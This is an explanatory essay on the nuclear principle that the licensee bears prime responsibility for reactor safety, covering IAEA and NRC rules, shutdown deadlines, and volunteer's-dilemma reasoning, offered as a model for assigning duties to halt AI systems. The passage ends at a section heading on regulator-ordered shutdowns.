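# The licensee's prime responsibility for nuclear safety as a model for AI halt duties

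## What does the prime responsibility principle say?

Under nuclear law and international safety standards, the organisation licensed to run a reactor has the prime responsibility for its safety and cannot hand that responsibility to anyone else. The principle bears on a problem that arises wherever several organisations have the power to stop something dangerous, which is that each may wait for another to act. A reactor's operator can shut it down, the regulator can order a shutdown, and the firm that built it may know of a defect that the other two have not noticed. Stopping is expensive, and each has some reason to think the decision belongs to another, so the reactor may keep running.

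AI systems pose a similar problem. One company trains a model, a second builds a product on it, and a third owns the data centres where it runs. Any of them could cut off the model, at least in part. If the model begins to behave dangerously, the first company may blame its customer's product, the second may expect the first to fix the model, and the third may know little about the model or the product. A rule like the nuclear principle, which names one responsible party in advance, would remove this excuse for waiting.

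At a reactor, the *licensee* is the person or organisation authorised to operate the facility; international texts usually call it the operating organisation. The *regulator* is the public body that sets safety rules, grants licences, inspects plants and can order a shutdown. A *supplier* is any designer, manufacturer, constructor or contractor that serves the licensee. In AI, the *developer* trains a model and controls its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A *deployer* uses the model in its own product or work, and a *compute host* runs it in its data centres for a developer or deployer. One company can be all three. To *halt* an AI system means to stop its training, its internal use or its public service, in whole or in part. A *halt duty* is a named organisation's obligation to do so when stated conditions hold.

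### The rule and its footnotes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that writes safety standards for the civil uses of nuclear energy and radiation. The first of the ten principles in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) places the prime responsibility for safety on the "person or organization responsible for facilities and activities that give rise to radiation risks".

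The principle uses "responsible" in two senses, being in charge and having a duty, so it is not circular to give responsibility to whoever is responsible. Somebody is in fact in charge of a reactor or a radiation source, and the principle gives them a duty. A footnote supports this reading, since it states that lacking an authorisation does not exonerate the person or organisation in charge. Someone who runs a radiation source without a licence therefore has the same duty as a licensed operator, and a licence only makes it plain who has that duty. For AI the footnote may matter more than the main text, because a principle of this kind could apply to a developer before any licensing system existed.

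Ordinarily there is a licence, and the IAEA holds that the licensee keeps the prime responsibility for the whole lifetime of the facility and cannot delegate it. The licensee may hire one firm to inspect its pipes and another to train its operators, and both firms will owe it competent work. But if the inspection misses a crack, the licensee still has prime responsibility for the safety of the pipes. In the same paragraph, the IAEA recognises that designers, manufacturers, constructors, employers, contractors and the firms that send or carry radioactive material have "legal, professional or functional responsibilities" of their own.

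According to a second footnote, the government or an employer may also assume responsibility for safety "under some circumstances", but the IAEA does not list these circumstances. Where no organisation is responsible for a radiation source, for instance because somebody abandoned, lost or stole it, government authorities have to provide for its control.

The IAEA then lists what the licensee has to do:

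- establish and maintain the necessary competence;
- provide adequate training and information;
- set up procedures and arrangements that maintain safety "under all conditions";
- verify that the design is appropriate and that the facility and its equipment are of adequate quality;
- keep safe control of all radioactive material that it uses, produces, stores or transports;
- keep safe control of all radioactive waste.

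The licensee must do all this in line with requirements that the regulator has established or approved. The listed duties do not include shutting down. One can derive a duty to shut down from the duty to maintain safety under all conditions, but the principle only determines who must act, not when. Licence conditions set the specific limits, such as the pressure at which the reactor must stop or how many hours it may run with a broken pump.

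The IAEA places the prime responsibility for safety with the licensee, even though the regulator has extensive powers over it. Nobody may build or commission a facility until the regulator is satisfied that the proposed safety measures are adequate, and a facility that runs for a long time may continue only if later reassessments also satisfy the regulator. The IAEA requires the regulator to have legal authority, competence, money, staff and independence from the licensee. It also acknowledges that governments and regulators have "an important responsibility" for the standards and the legal framework. The regulator's approval permits an operator to run the plant but does not relieve it of the duty to keep the plant safe.

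### From advice to obligation

The idea predates 2006, and it first appeared in the IAEA's own publications as advice. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the IAEA's director general, wrote a set of common safety principles, INSAG-3, published in 1988. It revised them in 1999 as INSAG-12, *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, and kept the original material with minor changes. In this version, the operating organisation has the "ultimate responsibility" for the safety of the plant, and it keeps all of that responsibility even though the regulator and the firms that design, build and supply the plant have duties of their own.

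The advisory group says that once the operating organisation accepts possession of a plant, it is in complete charge, with full responsibility and "commensurate authority". Its control over contractors is less direct, so it has to set up reviews, audits and, where necessary, approvals, using its own staff or agents. This pairing of responsibility with authority is probably the hardest part to carry over to AI, where an organisation might have to answer for a model that it cannot switch off. For example, a deployer can stop using a model in its own product, but it has no control over the same model in anyone else's.

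INSAG's principles were not binding. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, noted in his foreword that the report was not an IAEA safety standard. Most of the report describes well-managed plants instead of using "shall" to set requirements.

The principle entered treaty law between the two INSAG editions, through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in 1994. Article 9, which the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* quotes in full, requires each state party to ensure that the prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation rests with the holder of the licence. The state must also take "the appropriate steps to ensure that each such license holder meets its responsibility". The article binds electricity companies only indirectly, through the national law that states adopt as a result. The pressure on states to comply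 is mild. They write reports on how they comply, and the other parties review them.

The 2006 principles have a narrower legal reach than the treaty. They bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, states can choose whether to adopt them. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), the current edition of SSR-2/2, sets more detailed requirements under these principles for running power reactors. Its Requirement 1 gives the operating organisation, here the licensee, the prime responsibility for safety in operation, which includes supervising designers, suppliers, manufacturers, constructors and contractors.

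In DS532, the IAEA's draft revision of *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, Requirement 1 covers safety "at all stages in the operation" of a plant and uses the general term "external support organizations" for outside firms. A new paragraph would require that the plant's senior management have the authority it needs to ensure safe operation, and that the operating organisation provide the resources, information and support. The older wording treats the licensee as one actor, although the people at the plant may see a danger while head office controls the budget. The new paragraph appears to address that gap, and an AI company whose safety staff cannot stop a training run has a similar gap.

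The draft also requires the operator to specify contracted work in writing and approve it before it begins, make sure that outside staff who work on safety equipment are qualified, and monitor and audit its suppliers. The operator must designate an entity, often called the design authority, that is responsible for the safety of the plant's design throughout the plant's life. Someone inside the licensee has to understand the design even if the original designer stopped working on the plant decades earlier.

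DS532 was still a draft at its last recorded stage. According to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note*, six committees reviewed it before it went out for comment. The IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States* lists 5 December 2025 as the deadline for comments. *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025), in which the German reactor safety organisation GRS tracks such drafts, lists DS532 at Step 8 in August 2025, when other drafts had reached Step 13 and were still awaiting publication. The 2016 edition remains current until the IAEA issues a successor.

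### One national version

Article 9 lets each state choose how to secure the licensee's responsibility. In the United States, the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published its latest account of how the country complies in May 2026. According to that account, a federal statute, the Atomic Energy Act, secures the licensee's primary responsibility through the licence. Before granting one, the NRC must determine that the applicant is equipped to observe the NRC's safety standards and agrees to do so. Each licence then explicitly makes the holder responsible for complying with its terms and the NRC's rules, and the licensee is "ultimately responsible for the safety of its activities". Because the primary responsibility lies with licence holders, the account includes a part on how the industry maintains safety, which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body,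 developed.

The NRC carries out the second half of Article 9, the duty to see that licensees perform, through its enforcement powers. It can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or make an order that modifies, suspends or revokes a licence. A concern about public health and safety is enough for an order, even without a violation. An order normally takes effect after the licensee has had 30 days to ask for a hearing, but the NRC can make it effective immediately when safety requires it. Any person may petition the NRC to act against a licensee. Workers and members of the public also bring it roughly 300 potential allegations a year, and it has historically been able to substantiate about a fifth of them.

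The NRC's table of significant enforcement actions against operating power reactors lists 30 notices of violation from 2022 to 2024, but no fines and no orders. The regulator therefore did not use its power to order a reactor to stop in those years. These figures are weak evidence that the principle works, because they are as consistent with a lenient regulator as with an industry that corrects its own faults. They do show that in an ordinary year in the United States, the licensee decides whether to stop a reactor.

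### When the licence is gone

The duty comes from being in charge of the hazard, so it can outlast the licence. The IAEA's guide for regulators, *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, says that a licensee that loses its licence to operate should not be released from its prime responsibility unless the regulator so specifies. Where a licence runs for a fixed period, such as 10 or 40 years, a mechanism should keep the organisation responsible after the licence expires, until the site leaves regulatory control.

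The duty should outlast the licence because a permanently shut-down reactor still contains fuel that gives off heat and radiation, and somebody has to cool, guard and eventually remove it. If the duty ended with the licence, the regulator's most severe sanction, revocation, would leave nobody in charge of the plant's safety, and a failing operator could escape its obligations by giving up its licence. A licence may pass to another organisation where national rules allow, but only with the regulator's authorisation. All of this is recommendation, and national law decides what happens. GRS also lists a revision of the guide in progress, at the same stage as DS532.

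*SSG-12* also states that complying with the regulator's requirements does not relieve the operator of its prime responsibility. If an operator has met every condition in its licence and then discovers a danger that none of them covers, it cannot use its compliance to justify continuing to operate. This may be the most useful statement in the standards for a technology whose rules lag behind its hazards. It is also among the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can check compliance with a stated limit much more easily than the quality of a judgement.

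### "Prime" does not mean "sole"

The principle gives the licensee prime responsibility for keeping the plant safe, but other parties have safety duties too. People often take it to mean that the licensee alone is responsible, perhaps partly because they confuse it with liability channelling, a separate rule that directs compensation claims after a nuclear accident to the operator, whoever caused the accident.

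INSAG found it hard to define the duties of designers, manufacturers and constructors for every country, but it said they must at least provide a sound design and equipment that meets its specifications. The NRC can issue orders to people and firms without a licence, including vendors, when it finds deliberate misconduct. The licensee, the employer, the regulator and other branches of government share responsibility for preparing for emergencies. ElBaradei wrote in the foreword to INSAG-12 that each member state "bears full responsibility for the safety of its nuclear facilities" and that nobody can relieve it of this.

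Under the nuclear texts, two parties can each have "full" responsibility for one reactor, because more responsibility for the state does not mean less for the licensee. The state must have a working system of law and inspection, the supplier must deliver sound equipment, and the licensee must keep the plant safe whether or not the others have done their part.

Suppose a manufacturer learns that a batch of its pumps may fail. Under the prime responsibility principle, the manufacturer has its own duty to supply pumps that work, the regulator can require the fault to be corrected, and a licensee that hears of the fault must decide what to do about its reactor without waiting for either. If the licensee were solely responsible, the manufacturer could keep quiet and leave the plants to find out. An AI halt duty on the same pattern would give prime responsibility to one organisation, such as the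 developer. It would not excuse a deployer for leaving the matter to the developer when it saw its own product do harm.

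## Why make one organisation responsible for safety instead of several?

Nuclear law gives the licensee, rather than the regulator or the suppliers, prime responsibility for safety largely for practical reasons. The licensee's staff run the plant around the clock, know which equipment is under repair, and can shut the reactor down from the control room. A regulator often hears of a problem from the licensee, and has to establish the facts before it can defend an order. A supplier knows its own component well but may know little about the rest of the plant.

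INSAG-27, the IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), observes that workers are often the first to notice a safety concern, and that they and their supervisors should deal with problems immediately. It also argues that nobody else in the industry has as much to lose as the operator if suppliers do poor work, and that without the operator's leadership, responsibility spreads until "no single entity feels responsible".

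The argument against having several capable organisations share the duty equally is that each may wait for the others, even though three organisations that can each stop a reactor sound safer than one. The operator's knowledge and control explain why it can act first, but not why the duty shouldn't be shared equally.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which a whole group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice. Diekmann connected the game with "diffusion of responsibility", the term psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 for bystanders at an emergency leaving it to each other to help. A milder case is when a traffic light breaks on a busy road and every driver assumes that another has reported it.

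Suppose that N organisations can each halt a dangerous reactor. Each one that halts it loses *c*. If at least one does, they all gain *b*, which is larger than *c*; otherwise they gain nothing. Each must decide without knowing what the others will do. An organisation does better by waiting if it expects another to halt the reactor, and by halting it if it expects nobody else to, so neither choice is always best.

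If the organisations are alike, each may end up halting with some probability and waiting with probability *q*. An organisation that halts is certain of *b* − *c*. One that waits gains *b* unless the other N − 1 also wait, which happens with probability *q*^(N−1). In equilibrium halting and waiting must be worth the same, because otherwise every organisation would switch to the better option:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(N−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(N−1)).

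The chance that all N wait is *q*^N, and therefore

P(nobody halts) = (*c*/*b*)^(N/(N−1)).

If halting costs a fifth of what it gains, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Organisations able to halt | Chance that a given one halts | Chance that nobody halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A single organisation always halts because it has no others to wait for. As the group grows, each member becomes so much less likely to halt that the chance that none halts rises towards *c*/*b*, here 20%. Each organisation can expect to gain only *b* − *c*, which it could have had for certain by halting.

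*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that larger groups do worse even when several people may volunteer anonymously and only one of them has to act. It matters more whether the organisations can watch each other. With a reactor they usually can, since anyone can find out whether it is still running. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analysed this version, in which each player decides how long to wait in the hope that someone else will volunteer. The danger is then that each organisation waits for another to act and the reactor stops too late.

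The game also has N other equilibria, in each of which one particular organisation always halts and the others always wait, so a halt is certain and no effort is duplicated. But each organisation would prefer that another be the one to halt, and Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually cannot reach such an outcome without coordination. A law that names the licensee provides that coordination. The licensee knows that the others expect it to act, so it has no reason to wait for them.

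In this solution, however, the other organisations never act, which amounts to sole responsibility. Nuclear law is meant to preserve the duties of the regulator and the suppliers, so it has to give one organisation prime responsibility without encouraging the others to ignore the problem.

### What people do in the laboratory

The percentages in the table illustrate how waiting can arise and are not forecasts. The experimental evidence is mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite.

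Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member $10. Within 30 seconds, any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 in some sessions or $4 in others. If at least one did, the unlucky member received $10 minus that amount. When only one person could help, about a fifth refused to give up $1 and about two fifths refused to give up $4.

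In larger groups, each person was more likely to refuse, but the group was more likely to include someone who helped. With seven possible helpers, a cost of $4 and full anonymity, 55% of people refused. The researchers had formed the groups at random, so the chance that all seven would refuse was 0.55 to the seventh power, or about 1.5%. Under the same conditions, a person who was the only possible helper refused 40% of the time. The main reason larger groups did better is that some people like to be the one who helps. Between 15% and 36% of the subjects volunteered at the first possible instant.

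I don't expect companies to be so eager. In the sessions without anonymity, the proportion who volunteered at once fell from 36% to 19% when the cost of volunteering rose from $1 to $4. A reactor shutdown costs far more, and a company also has to explain the loss to its shareholders. Still, the experiment is a real problem for the claim that the volunteer's dilemma alone proves one responsible party is safer than several.

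The effect of group size may also be less regular than Diekmann's formula implies. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) added the assumption that players have some dislike of unknown odds. Large groups then always produce a volunteer, but in small groups the chance of getting one may still fall as members are added. Only a handful of organisations can stop any given reactor or AI model, so the waiting problem could persist for halt duties.

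### When the one party has too little to lose

The single organisation in the table always halts because it gains more from halting than halting costs it. Nothing guarantees this in practice. Suppose a shutdown would cost an operator $10 million, while continuing to run carries an expected accident loss of $4 million to the operator and $500 million to everyone else. An operator that considers only its own losses will keep the reactor running, and would do so even if the expected public loss were $5 billion.

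Naming one organisation therefore stops organisations from waiting for each other to act, but it does not give the named one a reason to act. The lone helpers who refused to give up $4 did so even though there was nobody else to leave the decision to. Naming one organisation could even make matters worse if the law tells everyone else to leave the decision to the operator. The reactor then depends on the one party that would rather keep it running, whereas in a group, a member with more at stake might have stepped in.

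The IAEA's advisory group expects the company's board to put nuclear safety before profits and share value, and to be seen to do so. In a footnote, it adds that directors also owe it to their shareholders to protect the investment in the plant, which gives them a financial reason to prevent accidents. But that reason covers only the damage an accident would do to the company, and it works only if the directors believe an accident could happen. A legal duty to halt can give them another reason by attaching a penalty to continued operation, provided that someone outside the company can enforce it.

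### Backup machines and backup people

When they can, engineers normally install backups rather than rely on one component. If three pumps each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). People may naturally hope for the same result from three organisations that can each halt a reactor.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which is hard to achieve even with machines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines how regulators and engineers use such calculations, mainly in aviation. One of its examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down, and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it made the same error and shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket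 broke up.

Machines designed to be independent can also fail together because the same people maintain them. When several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, investigators found that the same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and had refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that prevent leaks.

Unlike backup pumps, people may work less hard when they know others are doing the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure. Each guard might shirk, trusting the others to deal with an intruder. Each extra recruit also adds to the chance of hiring someone who works for the attackers and might disable the whole force, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Finally, managers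 who feel well protected may take more risks elsewhere, which Sagan called overcompensation.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews, and he thought that fewer reviewers might have been more likely to notice the error. This is only a conjecture about one accident.

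The effect of shirking depends on how strong it is, which nobody had measured at nuclear sites. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how sensitive Sagan's result was to his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards are otherwise independent, two together are 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, which makes six guards about 91% effective. With a 5% reduction per guard, six are more than 99% effective.

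Bunn thought his version more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their operators evidently do not find that the guards become useless. He added that a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, which hinders insiders. He proposed collecting data on force size from the mock attacks that American facilities already stage. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the conference version of the paper, common-mode failures made extra guards counterproductive and shirking added to the harm, while overcompensation did not by itself make the policy backfire. But he built the simulation largely from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can test whether they are consistent with one another but not how real guards behave.

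Sagan's argument is a reason against giving several organisations the same task and assuming that their reliability will multiply. It does not show that only one organisation should watch a dangerous plant.

### Different jobs for different organisations

INSAG wrote its 2017 report after the Fukushima accident. Before the accident, Japanese organisations shared a belief that their plants were safe. Japan had an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews, but this belief weakened them all, which is a common-mode failure among institutions.

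The group's remedy is based on the engineering idea of putting several barriers between a hazard and the public. The group, which advises the IAEA, divides a national safety system into a strong nuclear industry, a strong regulator and strong stakeholders, meaning workers, the public, the media, parliament and others with an interest in the plants. The three should be independent of each other and open to each other's criticism, which is part of what "strong" means here.

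The licensee is primarily responsible for safety, and the regulator for independent oversight. If the licensee fails to keep its operations safe, the regulator can stop them. If stakeholders see that neither is doing its job, they can press for change through politics. That process is slower, and better suited to reforming a weak regulator than to shutting down a reactor immediately.

This division partly solves the problem that the volunteer's dilemma left open. Sagan's guards all have the same job, so each can leave it to the others. The regulator and the licensee have different jobs, so neither can rely on the other in this way. The regulator has to check the licensee, and the licensee has to decide whether to run the reactor this evening, before an inspector visits next week.

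A licensee may still be tempted to wait for the regulator to act. Suppose a licensee on its own would miss one necessary shutdown in ten, and a regulator would catch half of those misses, so 5% of necessary shutdowns would never happen. If the licensee grows careless because the regulator is there and misses one in five, 10% would never happen, the same as with no regulator. The IAEA's rule that compliance does not relieve an operator of its prime responsibility is meant to prevent this carelessness.

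INSAG also wants several checks within the industry. Other operators in the country should hold each licensee to account, and foreign operators and the IAEA should review it. Each company should have a safety oversight unit outside the chain of command that runs the plant. This unit should report separately to the chief executive, and perhaps to the board in exceptional cases. A shift supervisor who wants to shut down the plant then has an ally whose performance does not depend on output. However, INSAG does not want workers to bypass their managers routinely, because managers cannot fix problems they never hear about.

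### Why the regulator keeps its distance

The regulator is useful as a backup only if it can see dangers that the licensee has missed or preferred to ignore. A regulator that depends on the industry for information, money or its staff's next jobs will tend to make the same mistakes as the industry, and one that must also promote nuclear power has a reason to keep reactors running. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) recounts that one of its chairmen made restoring the credibility of civilian nuclear power a priority and commissioned two major safety studies as part of that effort. Congress moved the regulation of power plants to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975.

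INSAG expects even an independent regulator to talk to the industry constantly, explain its decisions in public, and answer for them, normally through government or parliament. It asks parliament both to scrutinise the regulator and to protect it from improper influence.

The regulator also has to stay out of the operator's decisions. INSAG does not spell this out, but it follows from the separate roles. If inspectors decided when to open a valve or repair a pump, they would later have to judge their own decisions, and nobody independent would be left to do it. Operators would also get used to asking before acting, so a supervisor faced with a pressure reading that makes no sense would call the regulator when he should be shutting the reactor down.

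A regulator can order a plant to stop without having to run it. If the order is wrong, the licensee loses money and the public loses some electricity, but the licensee is still in charge of the plant and must keep it safe while it is shut down.

### What has changed in the United States since 2025

American policy has moved away from this model of an independent regulator. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that required traditionally independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review. His stated reason was that officials who use executive power should answer to the president whom voters elected.

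On 23 May 2025 he signed another, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. The new rules were to give the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may continue to operate.

He also told the NRC to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, under which any radiation dose, however small, adds to a person's risk in proportion to its size. The other is the principle that plants should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

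The government argued that the NRC had guarded against remote risks without considering the downsides of its caution. Very few reactors approved since 1978 had entered service, and Trump argued that the country needed abundant nuclear power for its economy, its security and energy-intensive industries such as AI. He also said that the no-threshold model lacked a sound scientific basis. The general point about the downsides of caution is fair, because a regulator that hears only about accidents has little reason to care about the power stations that nobody builds, and burning more coal as a result also harms a country.

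Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is putting pressure on established safety rules without well-tested replacements. They regard the national-security argument, based on a supposed AI arms race, as a pretext for making regulators less independent. They expect political pressure to skew cost-benefit analysis towards accepting more radiation exposure, and warn that hurried timetables may push regulators to license new designs before anyone has shown them to be safe.

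A deadline for a licensing decision need not compromise a regulator that has enough staff and can still refuse a licence. White House review of safety rules is more troubling, because the president has also promised many more reactors. INSAG accepts that governments should scrutinise regulators, but it warns them not to undermine a regulator's independence or even appear to do so.

The orders leave the prime responsibility with the licensee. If they make the NRC slower to object, more will depend on the licensee's own willingness to stop, which investment by AI companies may also be weakening. Guerra and Khlaaf note that these companies have begun to invest directly in the nuclear firms they want to supply their data centres, and they fear a conflict of interest. An investor that needs the electricity loses more from a shutdown than one that only wants a dividend, and it can make its views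 known to the people who run the plant.

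## How does a reactor licence create a duty to shut down?

Under the prime responsibility principle, the licensee must keep the reactor safe, but a shift supervisor with a broken pump also has to know whether to shut down today, next week or not at all. In the United States, the operating licence sets the rules for this decision. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires every reactor's operating licence to include technical specifications, which set out the conditions under which the reactor may run and what the licensee must do when the plant no longer meets them.

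The company that applies for the licence drafts the specifications. It derives them from its safety analysis, a study of what could go wrong at the plant and how the equipment would respond. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives an example in which the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the specifications therefore set that pressure as the limit. The NRC can add other specifications. Once it has approved them all, they become part of the licence, and the licensee needs an amendment to change them. The licensee therefore agrees to the conditions for shutting down long before it knows what a particular shutdown will cost.

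### Safety limits and automatic trips

A safety limit protects the physical barriers that contain a reactor's radioactive material by setting a bound on an important measurement, such as pressure. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and record the steps it took to prevent a recurrence.

The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model specifications for Westinghouse-designed reactors, limits coolant pressure to 2,735 psi and the temperature at the centre of the fuel to 5,080°F (about 2,800°C). The temperature limit falls as the fuel ages, and individual plants may have different figures. If a running reactor exceeds either limit, the crew has one hour to bring the measurement back within the limit and stop the chain reaction. If a reactor that has already stopped exceeds the pressure limit, the crew has five minutes to correct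 it.

A crew should rarely need that hour, because automatic equipment acts earlier. The specifications include the settings at which protective devices operate, and 10 CFR 50.36 requires the licensee to choose them so that the devices correct the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. A Westinghouse reactor typically runs at about 2,235 psi and trips at about 2,385 psi, 350 psi short of the limit. In a trip, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

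Engineers decided years earlier, when they chose the number, what level of danger justifies a shutdown, so nobody has to decide at that moment. The trip therefore avoids both the delay when organisations wait for one another and the operator's temptation to carry on. But it works only where instruments can measure the danger and engineers can calculate a limit, which may be difficult for AI. The licensee also has to keep the protective equipment working. If it discovers that an automatic system does not work properly, it must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting down.

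### Broken equipment and the repair clock

Most faults at a nuclear plant don't bring pressure or temperature near a limit. A backup pump may fail when it isn't needed, and the plant will keep generating electricity, but with less protection if something else goes wrong.

The rule deals with such faults through limiting conditions for operation, which set the lowest level of equipment or performance that safe operation requires. When a plant does not meet one, the licensee must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. The NRC requires a limiting condition for four kinds of item:

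- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the boundary that contains the coolant;
- the starting conditions that the safety analysis assumes, such as a maximum pressure;
- equipment that has to work to limit the harm from an accident;
- anything else that experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety.

Designers usually install two or more of each safety system, so that a single failure cannot leave the plant without it. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all power reactor licensees, calls the time allowed for a repair "a temporary relaxation" of this requirement. For example, its model specifications gave a licensee 72 hours to repair one of two emergency diesel generators. If the other generator had failed during that time, the plant would have had none.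 The completion time is a compromise between that risk and the disruption of shutting down for every fault.

The time limit starts only when the licensee notices the fault. Much of the equipment stands idle until an emergency, so the specifications require regular tests and inspections. They also allow some delay: a check due every 12 hours may take place up to 15 hours after the last one.

When a test result is doubtful, the licensee judges whether the equipment can still do its job. According to the NRC's *Operability Guidance*, inspectors review these judgements. Relying on the licensee's judgement is probably the weakest point in the system, because the licensee would lose money if it found a pump broken. The deadlines are precise, but they never begin if the company keeps finding reasons to regard a doubtful pump as working.

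### Thirty-seven hours to cold shutdown

Suppose that one of two cooling subsystems fails at 8 a.m. on a Monday, and that the specification allows seven days to repair it. The maintenance crew needs a part that the supplier cannot deliver in time, and at 8 a.m. the following Monday the seven days run out. If the specification does not state what comes next, a default rule applies, limiting condition for operation 3.0.3, which engineers call LCO 3.0.3. It sets these deadlines, shown beside those in the 1980 letter:

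| Step | Current deadline | In this example | Deadline in the 1980 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start shutting down | 1 hour | Monday, 9 a.m. | None |
| Hot standby | 7 hours | Monday, 3 p.m. | 1 hour |
| Hot shutdown | 13 hours | Monday, 9 p.m. | 7 hours |
| Cold shutdown | 37 hours | Tuesday, 9 p.m. | 37 hours |

In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still at 350°F (177°C) or above. In hot shutdown, the coolant is between 350°F and 200°F. The reactor reaches cold shutdown at 200°F (93°C), when the water is cool enough to stay liquid without high pressure. If the part arrives on Monday afternoon and the crew finishes the repair that evening, the licensee can stop the shutdown and return to power.

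Most specifications state the next step. In the seven-day example in the NRC's model specifications, the reactor must reach hot standby within six hours and cold shutdown within 36. The deadlines under LCO 3.0.3 are an hour later because that rule allows an extra hour for preparation.

If the second subsystem had failed on the Thursday, the licensee would have lost the rest of its seven days, because that allowance covered the loss of only one subsystem. The default rule, LCO 3.0.3, would have applied at once. The NRC explained in 1980 that it needed a general rule because equipment can fail in too many combinations for the specifications to list them all. LCO 3.0.3 also applies when the licensee has not carried out a required action, or when a particular specification refers to it. A licensee facing an unforeseen situation must therefore begin to shut down unless it can correct the problem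 first.

The total of 37 hours has not changed since 1980, but the time allowed for some of the steps has. The 1980 letter required pressurised-water reactors, the type that Westinghouse builds, to be in hot standby within one hour. The current rule allows seven hours, which leaves 24 hours for the final cooling instead of 30.

*Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021), a draft proposal by an industry group called the Technical Specifications Task Force, credits the 1980 letter with adding an hour to prepare, but the letter does not include that hour. Slides by the task force also date the change to 1980, so the NRC may have made it in a separate revision that year. The hour was meant to let the crew plan an orderly shutdown and warn the electricity grid operators.

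### Who may stop and who may restart

A licensee never needs permission to shut down a reactor, and the decision does not have to go to the company's head office. ANSI N18.7, a 1976 American industry standard endorsed by the NRC, gives the reactor operator the authority and responsibility to shut down the reactor if the operator judges that its safety is in jeopardy, or if a measurement passes a trip setting and the automatic trip fails. The operator holds a personal licence from the NRC, so a manager who overrules the operator interferes with someone who answers to the regulator as well as to the company.

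Restarting a reactor is harder than shutting it down. Under the same standard, the staff must establish why the reactor tripped and whether it can run safely before they return it to power. The NRC's model specifications also restrict moving a reactor towards full power while required equipment is out of order. The licensee may do so only if the specifications would let the plant run in that condition indefinitely, if it has assessed the risk and found it acceptable, or if a particular specification allows it. The restriction never prevents a change that is part of a shutdown.

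After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee may not resume operation until the NRC authorises it. After most other shutdowns, the licensee can decide to restart once it has corrected the fault and met the conditions in its licence.

| What happened | Who stops the reactor | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement reached a trip setting | Automatic equipment, or the operator if it fails | The licensee, after finding the cause |
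| The repair time ran out | The licensee | The licensee, once the plant meets its licence conditions |
| The reactor exceeded a safety limit | The licensee, if it has not already tripped | The licensee, with the NRC's authorisation |
| The NRC ordered a shutdown | The licensee, on the NRC's instruction | The licensee, on the terms of the order |

This asymmetry makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs the company a few days of sales, while a mistaken restart may harm the public. Once the reactor is off, the licensee also loses money every hour and has a reason to accept the first explanation that would let it restart, so an outside check is particularly useful then. The NRC requires its authorisation for a restart only after the most serious events, presumably because it could not investigate every ordinary trip without taking over the operator's job.

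### When the regulator orders a shutdown

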